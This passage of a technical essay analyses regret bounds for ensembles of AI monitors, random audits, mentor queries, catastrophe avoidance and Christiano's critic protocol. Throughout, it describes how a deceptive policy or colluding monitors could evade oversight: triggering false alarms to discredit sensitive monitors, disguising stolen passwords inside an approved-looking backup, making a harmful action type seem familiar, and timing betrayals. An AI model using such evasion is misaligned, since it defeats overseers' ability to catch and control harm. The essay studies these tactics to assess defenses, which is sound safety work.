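Christiano also warns that random checks can miss an important error. In his example, someone asks an AI whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is even or odd. The checker compares the answer with the AI's answers for the two halves of the range, then picks one half at random and repeats this until it reaches a single number that a person can verify. If the AI wrongly classes 1 as prime, its answers are all consistent with each other, but its answer to the original question is wrong. The check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts on average.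 Christiano concludes that checks need to focus on the cases most likely to be surprising.

An operator could focus audits on particular groups of actions. If 1% of a million actions involve passwords or keys, 10,000 audits can cover them all, whereas 10,000 random audits would cover only about 100 of them. A policy with information about this focus could move its harmful actions elsewhere, so the other actions still need some random audits.

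### Hedge with random queries

A reviewer who checks an action before it runs can prevent an error as well as reveal it. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) study this in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, with content moderation in mind, where human reviewers can examine only some posts. In their model, a query reveals the best decision before the learner has to act. Their algorithm sends a random share p of cases to review and runs Hedge on what it learns from them. In the version closest to monitoring, the truth about all other cases stays hidden.

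Its regret is at most the smaller of 2√(2T ln N / p) and 2 ln N / p². For 16 monitors and a million actions, the two bounds are:

| Share of actions reviewed | Bound that grows with T | Bound that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47,100 | 55,500 |
| 2% | 33,300 | 13,900 |
| 5% | 21,100 | 2,220 |
| 10% | 14,900 | 555 |

Surprisingly, a regret bound can stop growing even when the ensemble learns nothing about 99% of the actions. With p = 1%, the algorithm counts each observed loss 100 times to make up for the unobserved ones, so its estimates are right on average but noisy. For a learning rate η, the noise adds roughly η/p times the best monitor's loss to the regret, on top of the usual (ln N)/η. But the reviews also prevent a share p of the errors the ensemble would otherwise make. If η is about p², this reduction in errors cancels the effect of the noise, leaving a term of order (ln N)/p²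 that does not depend on T.

The bound is large because such a low η makes learning very slow. With p = 1%, η is about 0.0001, and each error that a review catches reduces a monitor's weight by about 1%. Reviews must catch about 70 more errors by one monitor than by a rival, which means about 7,000 more errors in all, before its weight falls to half the rival's. With full feedback, Hedge needs 147 more errors for the same drop. If the truth about every action came out later, the same 1% of reviews would lower the regret bound to 277.

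At a 1% review rate, the constant bound becomes the better of the two after about 1.4 million actions. At 2% or more, it is better by one million. Russo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate of 1/p² when queries are this frequent. However, the constant in their lower bound is tiny. At 1%, the bound rules out only regrets below about 4, so the true worst case may be far lower than 55,500.

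The proof assumes an oblivious adversary and a reviewer who is always right. As usual, the bounds are also weak when harm is rare. In the first section's example with 1,000 harmful actions, the guarantee would allow the ensemble a loss of 1,555 even with 100,000 reviews.

### Learning only from abstentions

An ensemble can learn from the cases it passes to its fallback instead of choosing cases for review entirely at random. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues consider a small device that can either classify an input itself or abstain and send the input to a powerful model on a server. The device learns the right answer only when it abstains.

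The comparator is the candidate that abstains least among those that make no errors. Besides the 16 monitors, the candidates include one that always abstains, so at least one of the 17 makes no errors. The ensemble keeps every candidate that it has not yet caught in an error. If these all give the same response, so does the ensemble. Otherwise it abstains with probability p to learn the truth, and if it doesn't abstain, it follows one of the candidates that gave a judgement.

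A candidate that keeps making errors in such rounds is unlikely to survive many more than 1/p of them. Adding up these errors over N candidates gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

errors ≤ 9N ln(2N/δ)/p,

with roughly pT more abstentions than the comparator. For p = 3.5% and 99% confidence, the limits are about 35,500 errors and 35,600 extra abstentions. They hold against an adaptive adversary. If errors grow as T^μ, extra abstentions grow as T^(1−μ), and Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off, even when the cases come from a fixed random source.

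A second algorithm, which uses weights, is better when the comparator rarely abstains. In the earlier example, the perfect monitor G abstained on 10,000 harmful actions. If the ensemble abstains at random 1% of the time and uses a suitable penalty for other abstentions, its expected number of errors is at most about 2,570, with at most 15,700 more abstentions than G. So it would stop most of the 10,000 harmful actions, even though it learns the truth only when it abstains. Choosing a suitable penalty requires a rough idea of how often G abstains, but Gangrade and colleagues also give a version that adjusts its settings as it runs.

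Researchers tested a related algorithm with 600 candidates on images and on readings from gas sensors. In the sensor test, the candidates used 8 of 16 sensors, and abstaining gave access to a model that used all 16. Every candidate made errors, so the researchers had to allow each one a small error rate before eliminating it. The ensemble's extra errors stayed within the range expected from the theory, and it abstained about as often as the best candidate, or less often. No adversary chose the test cases, so the results provide little evidence about how the ensemble would perform against a policy that looks for weaknesses.

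### Learning only from decisions

The opposite problem arises when the fallback stops an action and nobody investigates. The ensemble then learns the truth only when it doesn't abstain. The guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues in the last section extend to this case, but they assume that some fixed rule is always right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) avoids that assumption and instead limits the error rate among answers.

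The ExAUL system decides whether a language model should answer a question or say "I don't know". Each proposed answer has a confidence score. ExAUL draws a threshold at random from 1,000 possible values, and the model answers if the answer's score is at least that high. The user then reports whether the answer was right, and ExAUL updates the thresholds' weights much as Hedge does.

A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of about 1, and an abstention a loss of about α, the target error rate. One of the thresholds always abstains and has a total loss of about αT. If ExAUL's regret is low, then

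wrong answers + α × abstentions ≤ αT + regret, approximately,

which rearranges to wrong answers ≤ α × answers + regret. A low regret therefore keeps the error rate among answers close to the target, unless the system rarely answers.

An ordinary algorithm for this kind of feedback would learn only about the threshold it drew. ExAUL learns about a whole group of thresholds each round, because all thresholds below the confidence score would have led to the same answer and feedback, and all thresholds above it would have led to an abstention. Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(T ln H) for H thresholds, the same order as with full feedback. The ordinary algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of √H, or about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

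They also tested ExAUL against a simulated adaptive adversary. GPT-5.4 answered general-knowledge questions that a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, chose from two collections. The smaller model saw which earlier answers had been right and which the system had withheld. It was told that the system was adjusting a threshold and instructed to make the system give wrong answers and withhold right ones. The test ran for 15,000 rounds with a target error rate of 20%.

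At first, the adversary chose only hard questions. ExAUL abstained more, and the error rate fell. The adversary then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. ExAUL still kept the error rate below the 20% target, which is better than the theory guarantees. Over 15,000 rounds, the high-probability bound allows about 1,675 wrong answers beyond the target, or an error rate of 31% if the system answers every question.

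The test is useful evidence of how the algorithm performs against one weak kind of adaptive opponent. Lee and colleagues describe this opponent as a realistic proxy rather than an optimal adversary. It had no information about the algorithm or the confidence scores, and it could only choose from existing questions, while a policy can invent new actions.

Other experiments in the paper show that an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on one group of questions. In a stream where 80% of the questions came from the harder collection, GPT-5.4's error rate was 13.8%, against a target of 10%. Across different mixtures, the error rate was 16–21% on the harder collection and 5–7% on the easier one. In a monitoring system, the harder collection might correspond to the actions that cause most of the harm.

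ExAUL also had trouble with confident errors. On the harder collection, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the maximum score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score, so ExAUL moved towards always abstaining when the error-rate target was below 14.8%. Unreliable feedback affected it less. When the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the reports, the error rate exceeded a 20% target by at most 2.9 percentage points.

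For monitoring, the assumption about feedback matters more than any of these results. ExAUL requires feedback on each decision it lets stand. Users can often tell that an answer is wrong, but a theft that the monitor misses may go unnoticed, and then no one reports it.

### When harm is rare

We learn little from even reliable random audits if they contain almost no harmful examples. Suppose 100 of the million actions are harmful. One monitor catches 90 of them but also blocks 1,000 harmless actions. Another labels every action harmless. If each missed harm adds 1 to the loss and each false block adds 0.05, the first monitor's total loss is 60 and the second's is 100.

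A 1% audit examines 10,000 actions and finds one harmful action on average, but there is a 37% chance that it finds none. In that case, the only visible difference between the monitors is that the first raised about ten false alarms, so a rule that learns from the audits moves weight towards the monitor that detects nothing.

A deceptive policy can exploit this before it does any harm by proposing harmless actions that look suspicious. Sensitive monitors then raise false alarms while insensitive ones keep perfect records. If each false alarm counts as a full error, 1,000 of them are enough for Hedge to shift almost all the weight from a monitor that raised them to one that stayed silent, even with full feedback. The policy can then begin its harmful actions.

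Auditing every alarm, as well as 1% of the other actions, solves part of the problem. In the example, about 1,090 checks of alarms would reveal the 90 harmful actions that the good monitor caught, enough to distinguish it clearly from the silent monitor. The other 10 harmful actions raise no alarm, and there is a 90% chance that the random audits miss all of them. The operator can also add staged harmful actions to test the monitors. The operator can then get as many examples as needed without waiting for the policy to misbehave, but only of the kinds of harm that somebody has thought to stage.

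## Can a regret bound help when one mistake is too many?

An operator who finds out too late that a monitor was unreliable can give it less weight next time, but that doesn't help if the monitor missed a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can undo.

If every missed harm in the running example is a catastrophe with a loss of 1, Hedge's regret limit of 1,177 allows up to 1,177 more catastrophes than the best monitor would have let through. A low average loss doesn't rule out a catastrophe either. A policy that behaves well 999,999 times and then does irreparable harm once has an average loss of only one in a million.

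Giving a catastrophe a larger loss doesn't solve the problem, because Hedge's bound assumes losses between 0 and 1 and grows by a factor of B if the worst loss is B. If a catastrophe counts as a million false blocks, the regret limit becomes 1.177 billion false blocks, which is still 1,177 catastrophes. The limit falls below one catastrophe only if T ln N is less than 2, and with 16 monitors T ln N exceeds 2 after a single action. Even if the best monitor never errs, the sharper bound from the first section still allows a loss of ln 16, or 2.77 catastrophes.

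These rules learn from errors, so their bounds must allow for some errors. A useful guarantee against catastrophe requires a source of information other than those errors.

### Capping the loss and checking first

One such source is a check before a decision takes effect. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as B ordinary errors, and a decision has probability c of causing one. The expected loss is then cB, which can be very large. A modified version of EXP3 learns instead from a capped loss, the smaller of cB and a constant z. It also has each decision checked with probability at least cB/z, and a check prevents any harm. If cB is more than z, the decision is always checked, so the cap only lowers the loss for decisions whose harm would be prevented anyway.

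For a million actions, suitable settings are z = 10 and a minimum checking rate of 10%. If a catastrophe counts as a billion ordinary errors, the ensemble checks every decision whose risk is at least one in 100 million, and half of those whose risk is one in 200 million. Regret and the number of checks both grow as T^(5/6), regardless of B. For a million actions, that is 100,000 each, leaving out constants.

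The bound's constants are so large that, with 16 monitors and 99% confidence, the regret limit is about 3 million ordinary errors, more than the number of actions. But it still limits catastrophes, because each one would add as much loss as a billion ordinary errors. Even if ordinary rewards offset some of that loss, the expected number of catastrophes is at most about 0.004.

This guarantee requires two assumptions. First, at least one option must never carry a risk of catastrophe. Blocking every action may qualify, although a self-driving car can't always avoid danger by doing nothing. Second, the ensemble must have an estimate of c for every decision. The estimates must never be too low, and the checking rates based on them must not add up to more than a constant multiple of the ideal total.

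The guarantee depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires that someone can already distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in 100 million. A deceptive policy needs to find only one action whose risk the estimates understate.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* relies on a mentor instead of risk estimates. In each round, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who then chooses. In monitoring, the ensemble would be the learner, the input would describe the proposed action, the choice would be to allow or block it, and the mentor could be a person.

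Let μ_t be the chance of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If each round carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires an average risk of about one in 100 million per round.

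Regret compares the mentor's choices with the learner's on the same inputs:

regret = ln(product for the mentor) − ln(product for the learner).

With a regret of 0.01, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the mentor's, and with a regret of 0.7, it is about half of the mentor's. The aim is for the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows, while the share of rounds in which the learner queries the mentor also approaches zero. The total can shrink as rounds are added because the learner knows T in advance and is more cautious in every round of a longer run.

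The learner never observes μ_t. In practice, people can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. The learner sees only what the mentor chose, so its behaviour can't depend on the risks themselves. One run therefore satisfies the bound for every kind of catastrophe that meets the assumptions, so the operator doesn't have to list them beforehand.

The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A human mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe on each action would have a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million actions. The paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

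### Learning from similar cases

To ask less often, the learner has to apply the mentor's earlier answers to new inputs. The paper calls the assumption that allows this local generalisation. For any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, mentor's choice for x) − μ_t(x, mentor's choice for x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In words, if the mentor's choice was safe in one case, the same choice is nearly as safe in a similar case. The paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

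The paper proves that local generalisation alone is not enough. If the share of queries approaches zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The construction is simple enough to apply to the running example.

Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the operator can make at most 10,000 queries over a million actions. An adversary divides the range into 20,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether allowing or blocking is safe there. The wrong choice carries no risk at the edges of a section and a risk of L/40,000 in the middle, the most that local generalisation permits.

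At least half the sections never receive a query, and queries in other sections reveal nothing about them. About 500,000 actions fall in those sections, and the learner guesses wrong on about 250,000 of them. Each wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of L/80,000. If L is 1, these risks add up to about 3.1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4%.

In this proof, the inputs are random, the risks never change, and the adversary doesn't react to the learner. The difficulty comes from the mentor's rule, which can be so complicated that the learner can't use the mentor's answers in one region of inputs to predict those in the next.

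### Hedge plus questions about unfamiliar inputs

The paper therefore assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a class that would be learnable if no mistake were catastrophic. It covers two cases. In the first, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of errors an adversary can force from the best deterministic learner with full feedback. Any finite list of candidate rules meets this condition. In the second, the class has a finite VC dimension, and the adversary can choose only a spread-out distribution from which each input is drawn. A policy that chooses its own actions is unlikely to satisfy that restriction.

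In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a candidate rule using Hedge's weights and looks up that rule's choice.
2. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and uses the answer to update the weights.
3. It also asks if no earlier query on a similar input led the mentor to make the same choice.
4. Otherwise it follows the candidate rule.

So the ensemble never allows an action on its own unless the mentor has already allowed a similar one.

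Suppose inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and one of the 16 monitors always agrees with the mentor. For a million actions, the algorithm asks the mentor at random 10% of the time and counts inputs as similar if they are within 0.0001. By the bound for random queries in the last section, Hedge then makes at most 555 errors on average. Each error adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most 0.056.

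The similarity test and Hedge are both needed. Any of the 555 errors could be a catastrophe without the similarity test. Without Hedge, the learner might make a slightly wrong choice in every round, and over a million rounds, risks of 0.0001 add up to 100.

The number of queries is also limited. About 100,000 are random. The others are about unfamiliar inputs, and each either corrects an error, which happens at most 555 times on average, or confirms the candidate rule's choice. Confirmed inputs that share a choice must be more than 0.0001 apart, so there can be at most 10,000 for allowing and 10,000 for blocking. The total is about 121,000 queries. If each takes one minute to answer, keeping up with a hundred agents would take about 72 people working without a break.

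*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows that any rule that makes few errors with full feedback can replace Hedge. The majority rule's limit rises from 4 errors to 40 if the ensemble learns the mentor's answer only 10% of the time. The added risk of catastrophe then falls to 0.4 percentage points, with about the same number of queries.

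If one monitor is perfect and blocking is always safe, the earlier rule of blocking whenever a monitor that has made no errors so far objects is better than asking a mentor for help. It misses no harm and needs no mentor. Asking for help is more valuable when blocking could itself be catastrophic, such as blocking an urgent repair to a power grid. Asking for help also works for some infinite classes of rules.

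### How the cost grows with dimension

A realistic description of an action needs more than one number. With n numbers, the regret of the original algorithm grows in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), so it shrinks as T increases, and queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million actions, leaving out constants and logarithms, these give:

| Input dimensions | Distance that counts as similar | Regret | Queries |
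|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 373,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 811,000 |

With 10 dimensions, the mentor handles almost three quarters of the actions, yet the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe may still be only about 60% of the mentor's. The algorithm has to define "similar" broadly because covering a 10-dimensional space closely would take far too many queries. If L is 1, a single error can then raise the risk by up to 27 percentage points.

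The last row of the table would apply if the input were the 16 monitors' probabilities of harm, but the factors that the table leaves out make this case hopeless. If the mentor's rule is a weighted vote of the monitors, the VC dimension is 17, and including the factor of 17 ln T raises the regret from 0.66 to about 155. The algorithm also replaces the infinite class of weighted votes with a finite list of candidates, which may need up to about 10¹²⁶ entries.

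The general version by Plaut and colleagues needs fewer queries but has slightly higher regret. Its rates give a regret of 0.03 with about 32,000 queries in one dimension, and a regret of 0.53 with about 534,000 queries in 10 dimensions. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by querying.

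### Harmful actions that look familiar

Whether local generalisation holds depends on how the operator measures similarity. If the risk of ignoring a spot jumps at 3 mm, a good measure would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* points out that the learner only needs to find the distance to the nearest relevant earlier query. It doesn't need the value of L or a full description of each case.

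A deceptive policy can make even this distance misleading. Suppose a person has approved a routine backup, and the policy then proposes a nearly identical one with stolen passwords hidden inside. The person would block it if asked, but its measured distance from the approved backup is only 0.00005. If allowing the transfer is certain to cause a catastrophe, local generalisation requires L to be at least 20,000. Multiplying the majority rule's 0.4 percentage points of added risk by 20,000 gives a bound of 80 on a quantity that should be well below 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

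If the two backups have exactly the same description, the mentor would approve the harmful one too, because the theorem assumes that the mentor's choice depends only on the description. The learner's regret is then zero, even though the passwords are gone. The model doesn't cover a person who opens the file and finds the passwords, because that person is using information the description leaves out.

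Before attempting a harmful action, a policy can also propose harmless actions of the same type until the mentor has approved enough of them for the whole type to count as familiar. After that, only random queries would send actions of that type to the mentor. At a query rate of 10%, a harmful action that the ensemble's rule allows would get through nine times out of ten.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building one is a major open problem even when nobody is trying to fool it. In monitoring, the detector would have to place each harmful action far from every harmless action it imitates. A system that could do this would already be an excellent monitor, so requiring perfect distances comes close to assuming that the monitoring problem is solved.

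The operator could use a much stricter measure and count an action as familiar only if the command, the files it touches and the state of the system all exactly match an approved case. The policy would then gain very little from imitations. But almost every action would be unfamiliar, so the mentor would have to judge nearly all of them. The operator can't drop the assumption altogether either, because the original paper proves that without it, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's rule is simple and the inputs are spread out.

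### When actions change what comes next

So far, the mentor and the learner have faced the same inputs. But a decision can affect which situations arise later, and some of those may be impossible to escape. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls such a situation a trap. In its example, one action earns a reward of 1 every round, while another leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the learner doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

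The same obstacle appears in the impossibility theorem for policy regret, where one early decision determined everything that followed. Many learning algorithms avoid it by assuming that the environment resets or that every state can be reached from every other. Other approaches measure only how well the learner does from its current state onwards, so a learner that has fallen into a trap can still get a perfect score.

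Kosoy instead lets the learner hand a decision to an advisor. She assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It acts on its own only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible. Since the advisor takes only safe actions, the learner's action is also safe, unless the learner has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis.

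Regret is measured against the best possible behaviour rather than the advisor's, so the learner can end up doing much better than the advisor. With a planning horizon of a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the bounds are about 32,000 for regret and only about 32 for requests for advice. However, the regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. With 16 hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who is right half the time, it is multiplied by at least 117, which raises it above a million.

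A finite list of hypotheses is also poorly suited to a deceptive policy. If a policy turns harmful after a particular event and no hypothesis on the list includes that change, the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and do not need a list of possible environments. They compare the reward the learner earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, with each following its own path. They show that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also does well by this measure, without modification. Local generalisation must now apply to the probabilities of the next state. If the learner's errors change these probabilities by at most 0.004 in total, as in the one-dimensional example with the majority rule, the chance that its path differs from the mentor's is also at most about 0.004. The learner could lose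 the whole million units of reward on a different path, so the regret is at most about 4,000, plus 40 for the errors themselves.

In monitoring, the ensemble could be the learner and the AI policy part of its environment. Regret would then include the policy's reactions, which ordinary regret leaves out. But local generalisation would also restrict those reactions. If the mentor would allow one action and block another that is almost the same, then allowing or blocking the second action must lead to nearly the same future. A policy that turns harmful as soon as the ensemble blocks something violates this condition.

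### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider a learner that has no one to ask but can always abstain safely, for a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The learner starts with one situation in which acting is beneficial, and the reward for acting can change only gradually as situations become less like that one.

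Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance from the starting point is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because a single test could be disastrous and never testing means missing every benefit.

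Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region, whose radius is ln T for T rounds, or about 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until it has good evidence that acting there is harmful. Mistakes inside the region can be bad, but only to a limited degree, because the reward changes gradually. Outside the region, the algorithm always abstains, so it never learns whether acting would have been beneficial.

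With one dimension, regret grows as T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. The logarithmic factors raise this to about 1.9 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is useless at this scale. The bound also has a term for the benefits lost outside the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut note that an error in their model is irreparable only over a fixed number of rounds, because a long enough run could make up for any finite loss.

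The main obstacle to using the regret bound for monitoring is that it requires situations to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A deceptive policy could also propose a disastrous action that appears to lie inside the trusted region, and the ensemble would learn that the cell was dangerous only after allowing it.

### Pessimism about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution into the acting agent itself. Their agent considers a broad range of environments and weighs them by how well they explain its experience. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as some large negative number, such as −10. Once it has come to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and might lose a lot.

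The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, these random periods would still take up about 19% of the steps around the millionth step.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor in all but a shrinking share of steps, with regret growing only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove a safety result about events that a short computer program can recognise from the agent's history, such as "a file has left the company". If the program is simple enough, the agent's own reward-seeking behaviour will never cause such an event unless a mentor has caused it first.

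Until the event happens, the agent's experience can't rule out an environment in which the event brings the worst possible reward. The simpler the program that recognises the event, the more weight the agent gives to that possibility. This argument needs no measure of distance, and it gives the operator a direct guarantee about particular events instead of a limit on total loss.

The guarantee ends once a mentor has caused the event. If a mentor sends one harmless file outside the company, the guarantee no longer covers the event "a file has left the company". It might still cover a more specific event, such as "a file containing passwords has left the company", but only if a simple program can recognise that event. The guarantee can therefore fail to prevent a disguised theft, for much the same reason that local generalisation can.

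The performance bound is also very loose. With a worst believed reward of −10, one mentor, and an initial weight of 1/16 on the true environment, one term of the bound is about 16 million over a million steps, while the quantity being bounded can't exceed a million. The agent itself is idealised, based on AIXI, a theoretical model that no computer can run exactly.

More importantly for an operator, the safety result applies only to an agent that actually reasons this way. It suggests a way to design a safer policy, but it can't make an existing deceptive policy cautious. An ensemble that used the same approach to decide when to hand control to a person would still depend on its mentors being safe.

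## What if some of the monitors are themselves deceptive?

If an operator builds the monitors from the same kind of AI model as the policy, any reason to distrust the policy also applies to the monitors. A deceptive monitor judges actions accurately to keep its influence, then calls a harmful action harmless when that would do the most damage. The theorems for Hedge and SBayes already cover such monitors, because they hold even if an adversary chooses every judgement. They limit how often deceptive monitors can succeed, but not how much harm each success can do.

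### Few betrayals, at the worst times

Christiano's essay on adversarial errors, which was on Arbital by February 2016, describes two ways training might produce a predictor of this kind. First, training keeps whatever performs well, and a system can perform well because it wants to survive and recognises that survival currently depends on performance. Its behaviour may change once that is no longer true. Second, a predictor that reasons by Bayes' rule may take seriously the hypothesis that its world is a simulation that is about to end. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the correct one in almost every case, so evidence hardly ever counts against it. Christiano calls both scenarios outlandish, but argues that a system that can't cope with them probably has more ordinary weaknesses too.

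Each time the operator observes a betrayal, the monitor responsible loses weight relative to the honest ones, which limits the number of betrayals but not their timing. Suppose that 15 of the 16 monitors are deceptive and work together with the policy, while the last one is sound, meaning not deceptive, and never errs. Under the majority rule, with ties counting as harmless, eight deceptive monitors can get one harmful action through and lose their votes. Four more can then do the same, followed by two and finally one. The rule's limit of four errors holds, but the deceptive monitors can choose any four of the million actions.

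Hedge does worse because it shifts weight between monitors slowly. If the 15 deceptive monitors have matched the sound monitor on every action so far, all 16 have equal weight, and Hedge allows the first harmful action with probability 15/16. If the policy then proposes only harmful actions and the 15 label them all harmless, Hedge allows about 589 of them on average before the sound monitor has nearly all the weight. This is the (ln N)/η term in Hedge's bound.

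A deceptive monitor can do even more damage if it outperforms the sound one on something unimportant. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, another essay by Christiano, describes a predictor that gains a "point" whenever it beats its comparator on a trivial detail and loses one whenever it gives a wrong answer that matters. Suppose a sound monitor wrongly flags 10,000 routine actions that a deceptive one judges correctly. The deceptive monitor can then misjudge 10,000 harmful actions before its total loss matches the sound monitor's. If these are the only two monitors, Hedge allows about 9,850 of those harmful actions, and its regret stays within the bound.

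Christiano suggests also comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a strategy that consults it but relies on human judgement for important decisions. He calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". If the operator can identify the important actions in advance, the earlier method of pairing each monitor with a group of actions does something similar, because points a monitor earns on routine actions don't help it in the important group.

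### Giving a critic many chances to object

Since the number of errors is easier to limit than their timing, Christiano looks for systems that tolerate a few errors whenever they occur. Arbital's *Handling errors with arguments* describes his proposal, in which one AI proposes an action and another, the critic, may object. If it objects, the two argue and a person decides which is right. The critic gets 1 for a successful objection, −1 for a failed one, and 0 for staying silent. The proposer gets 1 if its action stands and −1 if it does not.

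The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. Some nearly optimal action is always available, and the proposer does almost as well as a method that finds such an action and defends it honestly.
2. For every clearly worse action, some argument would convince the person that it is worse, and the critic does almost as well as a method that finds this argument.
3. For every malicious statement, such as one that would manipulate the person into a wrong ruling, some argument would expose it. Another AI, a watchdog, does almost as well as a method that finds this argument.
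4. A further AI does almost as well as a method that can defend every innocent statement against the watchdog.
5. The payoffs of the proposer and critic add up to zero whenever they argue without malice.

"Almost as well" means with a regret of at most R, which the operator knows in advance. This limits how much payoff a critic can give up, even if it is trying to help a harmful action succeed.

If the critic has one chance to object to each proposal, the number of bad actions that get through is on the order of R, and so is the number of disputes the person has to settle. Christiano improves on this by giving the critic R chances in a row to object to the same proposal. A failed objection still adds only 1 to the critic's regret. But if the critic lets a bad proposal pass, it misses a payoff of 1 at every chance, so that single action adds R to its regret, which is the most its regret bound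 allows. With one more chance, it would exceed the bound. The proof counts each chance separately, although in reality the critic could win only once.

So for R = 20, a critic with 21 chances can never let a bad proposal through. But the points problem can undo this, because a critic that wins one objection its comparator would have missed earns enough points to let one bad proposal pass. Assumption 2 rules this out only if the comparator finds every winning objection. If the comparator is only as good as a human expert, the critic can still earn points this way.

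Christiano explains why the trick works by imagining the critic as a weighted collection of many smaller agents, one of which is drawn at random at each chance. He reads a regret bound of 20 as meaning that at least 5% of the weight is on sound agents. The others may be confused, or may be waiting for an opportunity to do something destructive. Twenty draws include at least one sound agent with probability

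1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A bad proposal therefore still has a 36% chance of getting through. This is consistent with the regret bound, which limits the average. Over 20 chances, a critic that objects 5% of the time gives up an expected payoff of 19. The operator needs about 90 draws to be 99% certain of catching a bad proposal. With 360 draws, the chance of missing any harmful action is below 1%, even if all million actions are harmful. The number of draws needed grows logarithmically with the number of actions, as long as the draws are independent and the sound share never falls below 5%.

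If the 16 monitors are separate systems, the operator can ask each one once instead of drawing from them, and pass every objection to a person, who is then certain to see the sound one. Repeated draws are useful when the mixture is hidden inside a single model, but not if that model gives the same answer every time, since 90 identical answers contain no more information than one. Christiano notes that a critic with low regret has to behave randomly, so a model that reliably stays silent in response to some trigger would violate the assumption about R.

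### How small can R be?

The proposal is useful only if R stays small as the number of rounds grows, and for many learning problems it does not. Christiano points out that R normally grows with the square root of the number of chances. A million proposals with R chances each make 1,000,000 × R chances, which gives

R = √(1,000,000 × R), so R = 1,000,000.

The critic would need a million chances to object to each action. The limit on disputes would be as large as the number of actions, so the person might have to rule on every action.

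Christiano sees two ways to keep regret from growing with the number of rounds. If the best strategy makes hardly any errors, regret can depend on that strategy's loss instead. For 16 candidate critics, one of them perfect, the bound in the first section is only ln 16, or about 2.8. Regret can also stop growing if there is a clear margin between the actions the proposer should find and those the critic must stop. But he does not work out either argument in detail, and says that this "could end up being a key challenge", since the whole protocol depends on it.

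Regret also depends on the number of candidates. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano distinguishes problems in which the learner can score every candidate after each round from those in which it has to try a candidate to find out how good it is. Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates (about 14 for a million possible critics) in the first case, and usually in proportion to the number in the second.

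Monitoring can easily fall into the worse category. If no critic objects, nobody rules on the action, so the operator doesn't learn which silent critics were wrong. Random audits supply some of this information, but checking only 1% of actions makes R about 100 times larger, so a critic with R = 20 would then need about 2,000 chances per action.

Each chance also requires more computation. If the critic runs for as long as the proposer, 20 chances make each decision take about 20 times as long, which Christiano thinks is probably unacceptable. He suggests that the critic could check every action for immediate, irreversible damage and fully evaluate quality less often. The critic could also examine the proposer's reasoning, which might be quicker than evaluating the action from scratch.

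### When nobody can show the harm

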